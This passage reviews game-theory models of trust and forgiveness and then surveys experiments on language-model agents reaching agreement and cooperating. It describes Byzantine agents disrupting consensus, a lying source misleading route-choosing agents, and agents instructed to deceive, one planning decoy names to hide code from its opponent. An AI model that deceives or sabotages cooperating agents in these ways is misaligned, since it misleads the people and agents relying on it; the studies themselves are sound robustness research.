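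An agent can break the cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Let p be its chance of cooperating after its partner cooperates, and q its chance after its partner defects, with errors included. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives the long-run cooperation rate for two identical agents as q/(1 − p + q). The next table applies this formula with 1% errors, and also shows what happens when the forgiving agent meets one that always defects and makes no errors.

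| Chance of forgiving a defection | Cooperation with a copy of itself | Payoff with a copy | Payoff against a constant defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 50% | 1.50 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| 1 in 3 | 97% | 1.97 | 0.66 | 1.67 |

Forgiving one defection in ten repairs most of the damage. Forgiving one in three helps well-meaning agents only a little more, and an agent that does so loses much more to an exploiter. A patient partner would still do better by cooperating than by constantly defecting, but forgiving more than about half of all defections would make defection the better choice. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves more generally that two agents using suitably generous strategies always return to mutual cooperation after an error, which permanent retaliation and tit for tat don't guarantee. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk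 and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that people also cooperate less under noise when their partner plays strict tit for tat.

How much forgiveness is safe depends on the other strategies in the population. Imhof and colleagues modelled a population of 10,000 players in which successful strategies spread. When cooperation was worth twice its cost, as in the forecast game, and no generous strategy was available, constant defectors made up the population 92% of the time. That fell to 30% when they added a version of tit for tat that forgives one defection in ten. The figure was 46% when the added version forgave one in three, and 89% when it forgave half.

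Another repair is win-stay, lose-shift, in which an agent repeats its move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and changes it after 0 or 1. If A defects by mistake, A gets 3 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes. A constant defector averages 2 against this rule, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation, because the agent cooperates with it every second round. Imhof and colleagues find that, in a population without the generous strategy, win-stay, lose-shift takes over only when the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost. They also note that the rule stops correcting errors when players move in turn, as purchasing agents answering each other's messages often would.

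### Ambiguous history

A tit-for-tat agent reacts to a defection regardless of its cause. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) study agents that try to work out the cause but lack the records to do so. Two groups take turns acting, and each decision is made by a new agent who sees only how the other side's latest act appeared. A friendly act looks hostile with probability π, but a hostile act never looks friendly. Each group is either normal or bad, and a bad group is always hostile. Normal agents want to match the other side, so the game is a stag hunt.

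One misperception can start a spiral of withdrawals. Suppose firm A joins a shared delivery, but a software fault makes it appear to firm B that A pulled out. B's agent pulls out in response, and A's next agent sees a real withdrawal. It can't tell whether B is hostile or reacting to something A appeared to do, so it pulls out too.

Let μ₀ be the initial probability that the other group is bad. Because a mistake in any earlier period could have started the spiral, an agent that sees a hostile act in period t should put that probability at

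μₜ = μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)).

In the earlier stag hunt, joint success yields 4, playing safe yields 3 and trying alone yields 0. With these payoffs, if π is 5% and μ₀ is 10%, an agent should try cooperating when the chance that the other firm is bad is below 21%.

| Period | Chance that the other firm is bad, given an apparently hostile act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 22% |
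| 11 | 20% |

In period 1, a hostile act is strong evidence that the other firm is bad, because there has been only one opportunity for a mistake. By period 11 there have been eleven opportunities, and one mistake is enough to keep two normal firms in conflict, so the conflict is now only weak evidence that either is bad. The agent in period 11 therefore cooperates whatever it sees. If the other firm is normal and perceives this correctly, cooperation resumes and the count of opportunities starts again from one.

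Making misperceptions rarer reduces conflict only modestly. When 5% of actions are misperceived, two normal firms spend about 25% of periods in conflict. At 1%, spirals start less often, but each hostile act is stronger evidence of a bad partner, so firms wait until period 43 before trying to cooperate again. Conflict still takes up 19% of periods, and the share never falls below about 18%, however rare misperceptions become. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the losses vanish only if both the chance of a misperception and the initial suspicion go to zero.

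A firm that knew its friendly act had been misread would realise that the conflict revealed nothing about the other firm's character, and would cooperate at once. But the agents can end the conflict without finding out who started it, as long as they judge that a mistake was likely. Spirals still end if agents don't know how many periods have passed, in which case they try cooperation at random, or if they can see any fixed number of past acts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's earlier version, *Cycles of Distrust* (2012), applies the same reasoning to breakdowns of trade and communication.

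Agents can escape mistrust this way only if they start out fairly optimistic and do better by cooperating than by defecting when their partner cooperates. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would always defect. The model therefore fits firms deciding whether to share a truck, but not firms exchanging forecasts that weaken their bargaining positions.

### Accidents that end trust permanently

*War Signals* (Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, 2013) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, one group decides in each generation whether to attack a second group, which doesn't know whether the first is trustworthy. In peacetime, members of the two groups meet in pairs to trade, and trade is profitable only if enough of them trust each other. The first group attacks when it would gain more from war than from trade.

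A trustworthy group normally keeps the peace if its neighbours trust it, while an untrustworthy group normally attacks. Occasionally, war is so tempting that even a trustworthy group attacks, or so unattractive that even an untrustworthy one refrains. The neighbours see every war but not the reason for it. When they update their beliefs, they allow for the chance that a war was accidental, meaning that a trustworthy group started it because the temptation was unusually strong.

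Suppose each kind of exception has a 10% chance. The neighbours start out 90% sure that the group is trustworthy. One war reduces that to 50%, and a second to 10%. Suppose also that once their trust falls below one-third, so little trade remains that even a trustworthy group would rather fight in normal times. Trustworthy and untrustworthy groups now both attack 90% of the time, so the neighbours can learn nothing from war or peace, and their belief stays at 10% forever. They correctly attribute even a long peace to unusual circumstances.

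A trustworthy group starts with a 1.2% chance of ever falling into this trap. The chance rises to 11% after one accidental war, and a second in a row puts the group in the trap.

Rohner and colleagues show that civil wars tend to recur. Between 1949 and 2008, a country that had a civil war in one five-year period was 36 percentage points more likely to have one in the next. Controlling for income, democracy, ethnic divisions and other factors reduced the difference only to 30 points. But spirals that eventually end would also make conflict persist from one period to the next, so these figures don't show which model is right.

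The models differ in several ways, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky identify memory as the key difference. Their agents see little of the past, so evidence can't accumulate, and each agent starts from the same fairly optimistic belief. The neighbours in the other model inherit a belief based on every war so far. If bad luck pushes that belief below the threshold, they stay pessimistic and receive no new evidence to correct it.

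In both models, the damage comes from a lasting record of what happened without a record of why. Recording the causes could therefore help trust, as forgetting can. In the first model, the spiral would end sooner if the agents' memory also showed who had misread whom. In the second, the neighbours would not lose trust over an accidental war if they could see that it was accidental. The reputation records discussed earlier have the same defect if they list C's failed deliveries but not their causes. Letting old entries expire would help C recover, but it would also help a real cheat.

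The permanent trap also depends on the group's character never changing. When Rohner and colleagues let it change occasionally, old evidence gradually counts for less. Suppose an untrustworthy group has a 10% chance per generation of becoming trustworthy, and a trustworthy one has a 5% chance of becoming untrustworthy. The neighbours' belief then climbs from 10% to above one-third in four generations, without any new evidence, and they can start learning again. A's opinion of C should likewise fade if C's owner replaces the underlying model every few months. If changes for the better were rare enough, the belief would settle below the threshold and the trap would remain.

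The trap can also disappear through trade, if some traders discover what the group is really like and pass this on to their children, and if families don't forget too quickly. Peace imposed from outside has no lasting effect in the basic model, because the neighbours learn nothing from restraint that the group didn't choose. A mediator that forces C to cooperate has the same limitation, because A gets its cement but doesn't learn what C would do without the mediator.

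### When mistrust changes incentives

In the war trap, the neighbours mistake a trustworthy group for an untrustworthy one, but they are right to expect an attack. Their mistrust has destroyed the trade that made peace worthwhile, so even a trustworthy group attacks nine times in ten.

The same thing can happen to a supplier. Suppose C can spend 1 on truck maintenance, which raises its reliability from 50% to 95%. C earns 4 for each successful delivery. It must decide before it knows whether A will order, and A can't see whether C has done the maintenance.

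| C's expected payoff | A orders | A doesn't order |
|---|---|---|
| C maintains its trucks | 2.8 | −1 |
| C doesn't maintain them | 2 | 0 |

If C expects an order, it maintains its trucks, and A is right to rely on it. If C expects no order, it skips maintenance to save money, its reliability falls to 0.5, below A's threshold of 0.6, and A is right to stay away. Both outcomes are equilibria. A may have wrongly judged C unreliable after two unlucky breakdowns, but A's leaving can cause C to stop maintaining its trucks and become unreliable.

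*Distrust Trap* finds several self-consistent levels of trust in a market of anonymous traders, some of which lead to better outcomes for everyone than others. It reserves the term "distrust trap" for changes in trust that do not improve welfare. It estimates from survey data that changes of up to about 6%, on average, have this result, so a small campaign to raise trust might achieve nothing.

An occasional test order would help if A only lacked evidence, but it may not help here. It would probably reach C while its trucks were in poor condition, and half the time it would add another failure to A's record of C. C needs a reason to expect enough business, and with these figures maintenance pays if C thinks the chance of an order is at least 56%. A could commit itself to six months of orders, or the other firms could return at the same time. Either way, someone has to rely on C before it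 is reliable again, or at least before they can know that it is.

### Mistaken and justified mistrust

A's mistrust of C is mistaken if C would deliver reliably on an order placed today, and justified if it wouldn't. Even justified mistrust may be avoidable, because C might be reliable if it could count on regular business. So A needs to know both how C would perform now and how it would perform if A trusted it.

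A cannot answer either question from its records. It sees the same seven old orders followed by nothing, whether C has kept up its maintenance or abandoned it. C knows the state of its trucks, but it would claim they were in good order even if they were not. C may not know what A believes, or whether A left because of the breakdowns, a false report from D or a better price elsewhere.

Watching an agent's behaviour doesn't always show whether it can be trusted. In the war trap, trustworthy and untrustworthy groups attack equally often. In a spiral of misperceptions, each side sees real hostility, but much of that hostility is a response to its own acts. Two normal firms in such a spiral can each have good reason to suspect the other.

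A series of test orders would give A better evidence than any of this. A well-maintained C has a 77% chance of filling five orders in a row, compared with 3% for a neglected one. But the tests may also change C's reliability. C might take the first order as a sign that business was returning and repair its trucks. Five good deliveries would then show that A can rely on C now, but not that A was wrong to stay away.

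## Experiments on agreement among language-model agents

The proofs about agreement assume that every correct agent follows a fixed procedure. Language-model agents usually get a goal in ordinary language and have to work out together how to reach it. Researchers have tested how often they succeed, first with simple numbers and then with questions that have right answers.

### Agreeing on a number

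Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each honest agent a random whole number between 0 and 50 and told the group to settle on one number. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sends the others a number with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counts as valid agreement if all the honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

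A short program could solve this task in one round without Byzantine agents by having each agent send its starting number and adopt the lowest. The language-model agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8%. Across both models, the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

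In some of these runs, the instructions included a warning that Byzantine agents might be present, although none were. The warning cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time to agreement. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any unfamiliar counterparty may be hostile, but this result suggests that doing so makes it harder for honest agents to agree with one another.

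### Why most failures were stalemates

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent made valid agreement much rarer. Almost all failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely ended on an invalid number or on different numbers.

The voting rule explains much of this. If the Byzantine agents don't vote to stop, a few hesitant honest agents are enough to keep the game running. The Byzantine agents can end the game badly only if several honest agents vote to stop by mistake.

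| Byzantine agents | Votes needed to stop | Hesitant honest agents needed for a stalemate | Mistaken honest votes needed for a bad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 of 11 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 of 12 | 1 | 4 |

The instructions also made stalemates more likely. Berdoz and colleagues told the Byzantine agents that they would win if time ran out, so these agents had no reason to promote a particular number. The honest agents received two conflicting conditions for winning. One required every agent to propose the same number, and the other required only the honest agents to do so. An honest agent that took the first condition literally would never vote to stop while a Byzantine agent kept proposing a different number.

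The rarity of bad numbers is weak evidence that language-model agents could resist a rival that wanted a specific outcome, such as a Sunday delivery. The attackers were also unusually constrained. They could not send different messages to different agents, forge identities or block messages, so every honest agent always saw the same proposals.

### Trimming what the agents see

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Their game runs for a fixed number of rounds, with no vote to stop, and the group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number at the end, whoever first proposed it. If agents that started at 10, 12 and 20 settle on 14, Anand and Pappas count that as a success, while Berdoz and colleagues would count it as a failure. The two studies' success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

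Under the 3f + 1 rule, a suitable procedure would let 15 honest agents reach agreement despite up to seven Byzantine agents. The prompted agents often failed with far fewer. With six Byzantine agents, none of 30 runs succeeded, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then had software trim the list before the model saw it, with f set to the number of attackers, and the success rate rose to nearly 100%. They repeated the comparison at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, with ten runs for each entry in the table.

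| Temperature | Two attackers | Two attackers, trimmed | Four attackers | Four attackers, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The defender doesn't need to know the exact number of attackers. When the software always removed the six highest and six lowest numbers, all the runs succeeded, whether there were four attackers, two or none. Without trimming, the group with no attackers had succeeded only 60% of the time. Removing twelve numbers from a group of 15 leaves about three, all near the middle, so the agents have little left to disagree about. Trimming probably helps partly by making the task easier for a small model, whether or not there is an attack.

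The samples are small, and ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. The attacks also suited the defence, because Anand and Pappas told the attackers to push towards 0 or 50 and did not tell them about the trimming. This is probably why trimming kept working with more than seven attackers. An attacker that stayed within the honest agents' range could do better. On a network where some agents could not contact each other, trimming made little difference because the agents usually agreed without it.

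The classical proof also requires each agent to choose a new number between the ones that remain after trimming, and a language model may not do so. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters revise a stated probability after hearing another agent's. In 73,080 exchanges, the models sometimes moved past the other agent's probability or away from it. If agents at 10 and 12 can each move 1 outside that range, they may end up at 9 and 13, which doubles the gap between them. Using software to compute the average would restore the guarantee, but the models would then contribute only their starting numbers.

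### Choosing among written answers

Trimming doesn't work on written answers because they have no natural order. Someone has to judge them instead, and some of the judges may be Byzantine.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, have worker agents write answers and separate evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria, including factual accuracy and logic. Software combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores move this point much less than they would move an average. The answer with the highest combined score is selected.

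The method assumes that most evaluators are honest and can recognise a good answer. On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, it chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. They estimated those two scores without running the systems, by assuming that the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way or halfway down the list.

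Jo and Park tested resistance to attack on a single question, with eight honest evaluators. The right answer won against six Byzantine evaluators but lost against seven, even though the honest evaluators were still a majority. The seven attackers gave identical scores while the honest evaluators disagreed, which probably gave the attackers disproportionate influence. The Byzantine worker's answer was easy to spot, because Jo and Park simulated such workers by inserting advertisements and altering figures.

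In Zheng, Chen and colleagues' *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version the agents state their confidence, and in another a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity. With the classifier and a fully connected network, one right agent in seven was enough to bring all seven to the right answer. Six attackers among seven agents would be far more than the classical limit allows, but the other six agents here were mistaken rather than attackers.

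The six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, that tried to answer correctly and did not lie about their confidence. Zheng and colleagues also used just ten problems for each task, chosen because strong models tended to solve them and weak ones did not. The method therefore assumes that agents report their confidence honestly and that more confident agents are more often right. Even under these conditions, the result depended on how the agents were connected. When all messages passed through a weak agent at the centre, only 29% of the agents ended up with the right answer.

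Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when a Byzantine agent sends a weak model's answers and claims complete confidence in them. They also propose a method in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to a fixed number that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The table shows the accuracy of the stronger honest agents before and after six rounds, in fully connected groups of seven.

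| Test | Stronger honest agents | Byzantine agents | Confidence reported by sender | Confidence judged by receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

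A single dishonest agent was enough to ruin the method that trusts agents' reported confidence. Having the receiving agent judge answers itself prevented most of the damage, but this works only if honest agents can tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that is confidently wrong will discard the answers that could correct it. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attacker, which did not try to write persuasive wrong answers.

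The stronger agents in these four tests would also have done slightly better without talking. In the HMMT test, four of the seven agents had the right answer to every question at the start, so an immediate majority vote would have scored 100%. Six rounds of judging and revising took 91 model calls per question instead of seven and produced a lower score. But weaker agents gained from the exchange in most of the tests that included them.

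### Why the theorems still hold

Neither experiment contradicts the theorems, although Anand and Pappas's agents failed to agree in a setting where agreement is theoretically possible, and Zheng and colleagues' agents reached agreement in one where the theorems seem to rule it out.

When N ≥ 3f + 1, the theorem guarantees that a working procedure exists, but not that a group of agents will find it or stick to it. Under the theorem's strict definition of a correct agent, all 15 of Anand and Pappas's honest agents could count as faulty because they improvised, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about their group.

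Below the limit, the theorem implies that every procedure fails against some attack, but not that every attack works, and a weak model trying to solve the task is hardly an attack. The tasks also differ. An agent can check a mathematical answer for itself, so one agent with a sound solution may persuade six others, whereas the Byzantine generals cannot check what the commander really ordered.

Berdoz and colleagues' definition of valid agreement is also stricter than the theorem's. Suppose nine agents, one of them Byzantine, propose nine different numbers. If the Byzantine agent otherwise behaves honestly, nobody can tell which number is illegitimate, and any procedure might choose it. No procedure can therefore guarantee valid agreement in this stricter sense, even though nine agents are more than enough to tolerate one Byzantine agent under the usual definition. This limit does not explain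 the failures that Berdoz and colleagues observed, since nearly all of those were timeouts.

### Tests on stronger models

The models in both number games were small even when the studies appeared. Several tests from 2026 use much stronger models. Except for Lee and colleagues' HMMT test, however, these tests either include no traitors or do not require the agents to settle on a single value.

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Each of four agents received one private fact about a staffing problem, and the group exchanged estimates for ten rounds. Gao counted a run as a success if the group's median was within one worker of the right answer for every role and the agents' estimates were equally close to one another. The agents succeeded in 220 of 240 runs when they explained their estimates and in 8 when they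 sent only numbers.

A harder version gave six agents facts that included two descriptions of the same contract and a contract that had been cancelled. Success with explanations fell to 92 of 240 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 38, and the other four models in at most 5 each. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because Gao told the agents that the median would decide and never asked them to agree.

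Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the facts about a choice were split among four agents so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. After a discussion, most of the group voted for the right option about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time with other Claude models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups went wrong by failing to pool what they knew.

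Larger groups have more trouble. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, each of which had to give the complete answer. The best of three large open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time. On the simplest tasks, it earned 88% in partial credit but succeeded only 62% of the time, which means many groups came close without every agent reaching the right answer.

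Identical models in identical situations tend to make the same move, which creates another difficulty when agents have to make different choices. Ben-Or's protocol uses coin tosses to break this kind of symmetry. *DPBench* (2026) measures how often agents competing for shared resources block one another. When they acted simultaneously, agents running GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and agents running Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random. With only 20 runs for each of those two models, the GPT-5.2 result is not clearly worse than chance.

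Similar reasoning can help agents reach the same answer when they need to agree. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents running the same model had to resolve conflicts, mostly between two agents over the same goal. With five of the seven models tested, the agents agreed on more than 90% of the conflicts in the first round. One of the best models, Gemma 4 12B, is smaller than Qwen3-14B, so size alone doesn't determine whether agents can agree. However, this task was much easier than getting 16 agents to settle on one of 51 numbers.

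None of these studies repeats the number game with traitors on a leading model. The 41.6% figure comes from two small models, and current leading models would probably do much better because a one-line rule can solve the game. It is unknown whether they would still agree with a capable attacker among them.

### Conversation or protocol

When agents try to agree by conversation, their owners can only measure how often they succeed, and have to measure it again whenever the model, the instructions or the group changes. A conventional protocol guarantees agreement whatever the model, as long as software counts the votes and few enough agents are Byzantine. The protocol is therefore the better choice for the final decision.

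Having software adopt the median is a poor substitute for discussion beforehand, though. Gao's agents almost never found the right answer from numbers alone, even though each estimate's difference from the shared baseline gave a clue to the fact behind it. Once the agents had explained their estimates, they didn't have to agree for the median to be accurate. In the harder staffing task, the median was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, but the agents were close to one another in only 92 of those. Software that adopted the median would have produced one accurate decision in all 164.

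The purchasing agents could work the same way. They could first discuss which sites will be open, and then each sign a message containing only a day. Software would count the votes and apply the quorum of three.

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to have agents certify their reasons as well as their verdicts, and to filter out doctored reasoning by measuring how far its meaning was from the rest. Honest agents' explanations varied so much that most of the doctored ones fell within the normal range. A shorter, stricter answer format reduced the honest variation twentyfold and made the doctored answers stand out.

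A protocol can also fail when software correctly follows a flawed rule. Xu and colleagues found that two Byzantine agents could control the outcome of the researchers' own protocol. Eight honest agents had split five to three, and the attackers joined the smaller side to make a tie. The published tie-breaking rule favoured that side, so the protocol certified the minority's verdict with five valid signatures. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote. A quorum of seven, which ten agents need to prevent conflicting decisions when two are Byzantine, would also have stopped the attack.

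A fixed rule for settling conflicts can waste the agents' judgement. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* compared letting the models decide with a rule that the lowest-numbered agent wins each conflict, which always produces agreement. Teams finished sooner on average when the models decided, and failed trials fell from 37 under the rule to 9. A random draw settled the conflicts the agents could not, so they could use their judgement without risking a stalemate.

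Discussion also gives a rival's agent a chance to mislead the others before they vote. Gao's agents all told the truth. Anthropic tested agents that chose routes using reports from four sources. One source lied, and the agents were not warned that any source might be unreliable. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time no matter how often that source lied, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. If the purchasing agents believed a false report that the depot was closed on Tuesday, the protocol would still get them all to order for the same day, but it would be the wrong day.

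## Experiments on trust mechanisms with language-model agents

Most agents in the consensus experiments had no reason to prefer one answer to another. When agents can gain at each other's expense, they also need a reason to cooperate. In theory, repeated interactions, reputations, mediators and contracts can each give them one. Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models cooperate under each.

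### Six models and four games

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that writes out its reasoning before answering and one that doesn't. All date from 2025 or earlier. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels so that a model couldn't recognise a famous game by name. They ran every combination of models three times, except under the reputation mechanism, where partners had to change. Each model made more than 8,000 decisions.

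One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for the stock forecasts. The others were:

- A public goods game. Each of three players can pay 1 point into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. A contribution therefore costs the giver 1 point and returns 0.5 to each player.
- The traveller's dilemma. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise both earn the lower price, plus 2 for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other.
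- A trust game. An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

Without any mechanism, almost every model defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the exception, cooperating about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Earlier studies had found that reasoning models were especially uncooperative, but here the models that answered without reasoning defected too. Defection in one-shot dilemmas like these isn't in itself evidence of mistrust.

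The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero means everyone defects, and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
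| Reputation, with past partners' records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal the share of cooperative moves. In the trust game, the two players earn a total of 20 points whenever the investor invests, even if the partner keeps everything. The 89% under repetition therefore measures how often investors trusted their partners, but doesn't measure how often the partners deserved that trust.

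### Why contracts and mediators did best

Under both of these mechanisms, each agent proposed a design and the group voted on the proposals, so one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Under repetition and reputation, by contrast, each agent had to find a cooperative strategy for itself and keep to it.

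Contracts beat mediators mainly because they were easier for weaker models to use. Once everyone has signed a good contract, cooperating gives a higher payoff. With a mediator, an agent still has to recognise that delegating is its best move, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". If a mediator cooperates only when all three players delegate, a single agent that doesn't delegate stops it from cooperating, which may partly explain why mediators scored only 47% in the public goods game.

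Contracts can also shift earnings from one signer to another. The version of Gemini without reasoning earned more under contracts than it would have if every agent had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed, although its score varied widely between runs. A purchasing agent can lose money under a perfectly enforced contract if it agrees to terms that are bad for it.

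Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt as a check, and the mechanisms ranked differently. Players who hunt the stag together earn 5 each. Agents earned an average of 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 when they could see their partner's record. Contracts may have been too complicated for the weaker models. So if the firms only doubt whether the others will join the shared truck, showing one another their records might work better than negotiating penalties.

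### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

The average fell from 59% under repetition to 32% when agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record. It fell further to 23% when the record also covered past partners. The extra information should have helped in theory, but the models may have had trouble using the longer records.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, cooperation dropped from 54% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues report that cooperation under repetition was not sensitive to this chance in the same way.

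Part of the trouble began in the first round, before any agent had a record. In that round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected or undercut 50% to 100% of the time. In later rounds, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

The models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. This doesn't show that the partner's cooperation made the models less cooperative, because partners without a record appear only in the first round, before anyone has seen a defection. In later rounds, an agent may have lost points to several partners and may have defections on its own record, which give the next partner a reason to defect. The record also covers three rounds, so a partner that cooperated last time may have defected in the two rounds before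 that. Still, the comparison suggests that a single cooperative move didn't restore the trust that strangers started with.

A calculation shows how this can keep cooperation low. Suppose agents cooperate with 80% of partners that cooperated in the last round and with 10% of those that defected. If a share x of agents cooperated in one round, 0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) will cooperate in the next, and the share settles at one third. Nine in ten defections are then responses to a partner's previous defection, which was often itself a response to an earlier one. Most agents that look like cheats are therefore reacting to a partner's record.

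### When better-paid models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switch to whichever models earn more. All six models started with equal shares, and a model's share grew when it earned more than the average. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 7% to 2% as the more cooperative models died out. But the score rose to 99% under repetition and to 100% under mediators and contracts. The researchers left out reputation because the simulation needs a payoff for each fixed combination of models.

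The simulation changed only the models' shares, so no model learned anything. The results show that some of the six models already cooperated almost perfectly with each other, and that the low averages came partly from mixing them with models that didn't. In the repeated traveller's dilemma, for example, the score rose from 36% to 100%. This is encouraging for firms that can choose whom to deal with, but less helpful for a firm whose only cement supplier uses one of the less cooperative models.

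### Programs that read each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write Python programs that could read the opponent's code. They first tested whether models understand such code by asking them whether each of 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled the names in the code.

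Next, a model called Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each. Before each new match, the model received the program its opponent had used in the previous one. During the match, each program also received the other's current code. Some agents were instructed only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive wherever it helped.

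The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead. One deceptive agent planned to use harmless-sounding names and a decoy function to hide a routine that predicted its opponent's next move. The finished program had no decoy, and anyone who read past the names could see the prediction.

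The deceptive and score-maximising agents took some points from the cooperative ones, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. When they simulated selection in the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. They also tried a harder game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins even when the other player loses more than they gain. In that game, the score-maximising agents displaced both other types.

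Transparency may have contributed little to the cooperation. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, settling on variants of tit for tat. Ordinary repetition, over ten matches of ten rounds each, could explain most of the cooperation.

In a separate test that relied more directly on reading code, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two programs in each pair independently, with instructions that each should cooperate with programs similar to itself. The programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves, although programs that demand an exact match would almost certainly have defected. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat, and no program was instructed to exploit the others. The test shows that independently written programs can cooperate, but not that they can safely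 identify which programs to cooperate with.

### Strategies in ordinary language

Glass's tournament has no repetition, so any cooperation has to come from transparency. One player, the dictator, reads the recipient's written strategy and then either splits a sum with the recipient or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 applied each of nine strategies as the dictator, paired with each of the nine as the recipient, so every strategy also faced itself. The dictator split the sum in 55 of the 81 cases.

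The strategy that shares only with those who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4, because only the unconditional sharer gave it anything. A cheat in this game can't build up trust by behaving honestly first, because every dictator can read what it would do.

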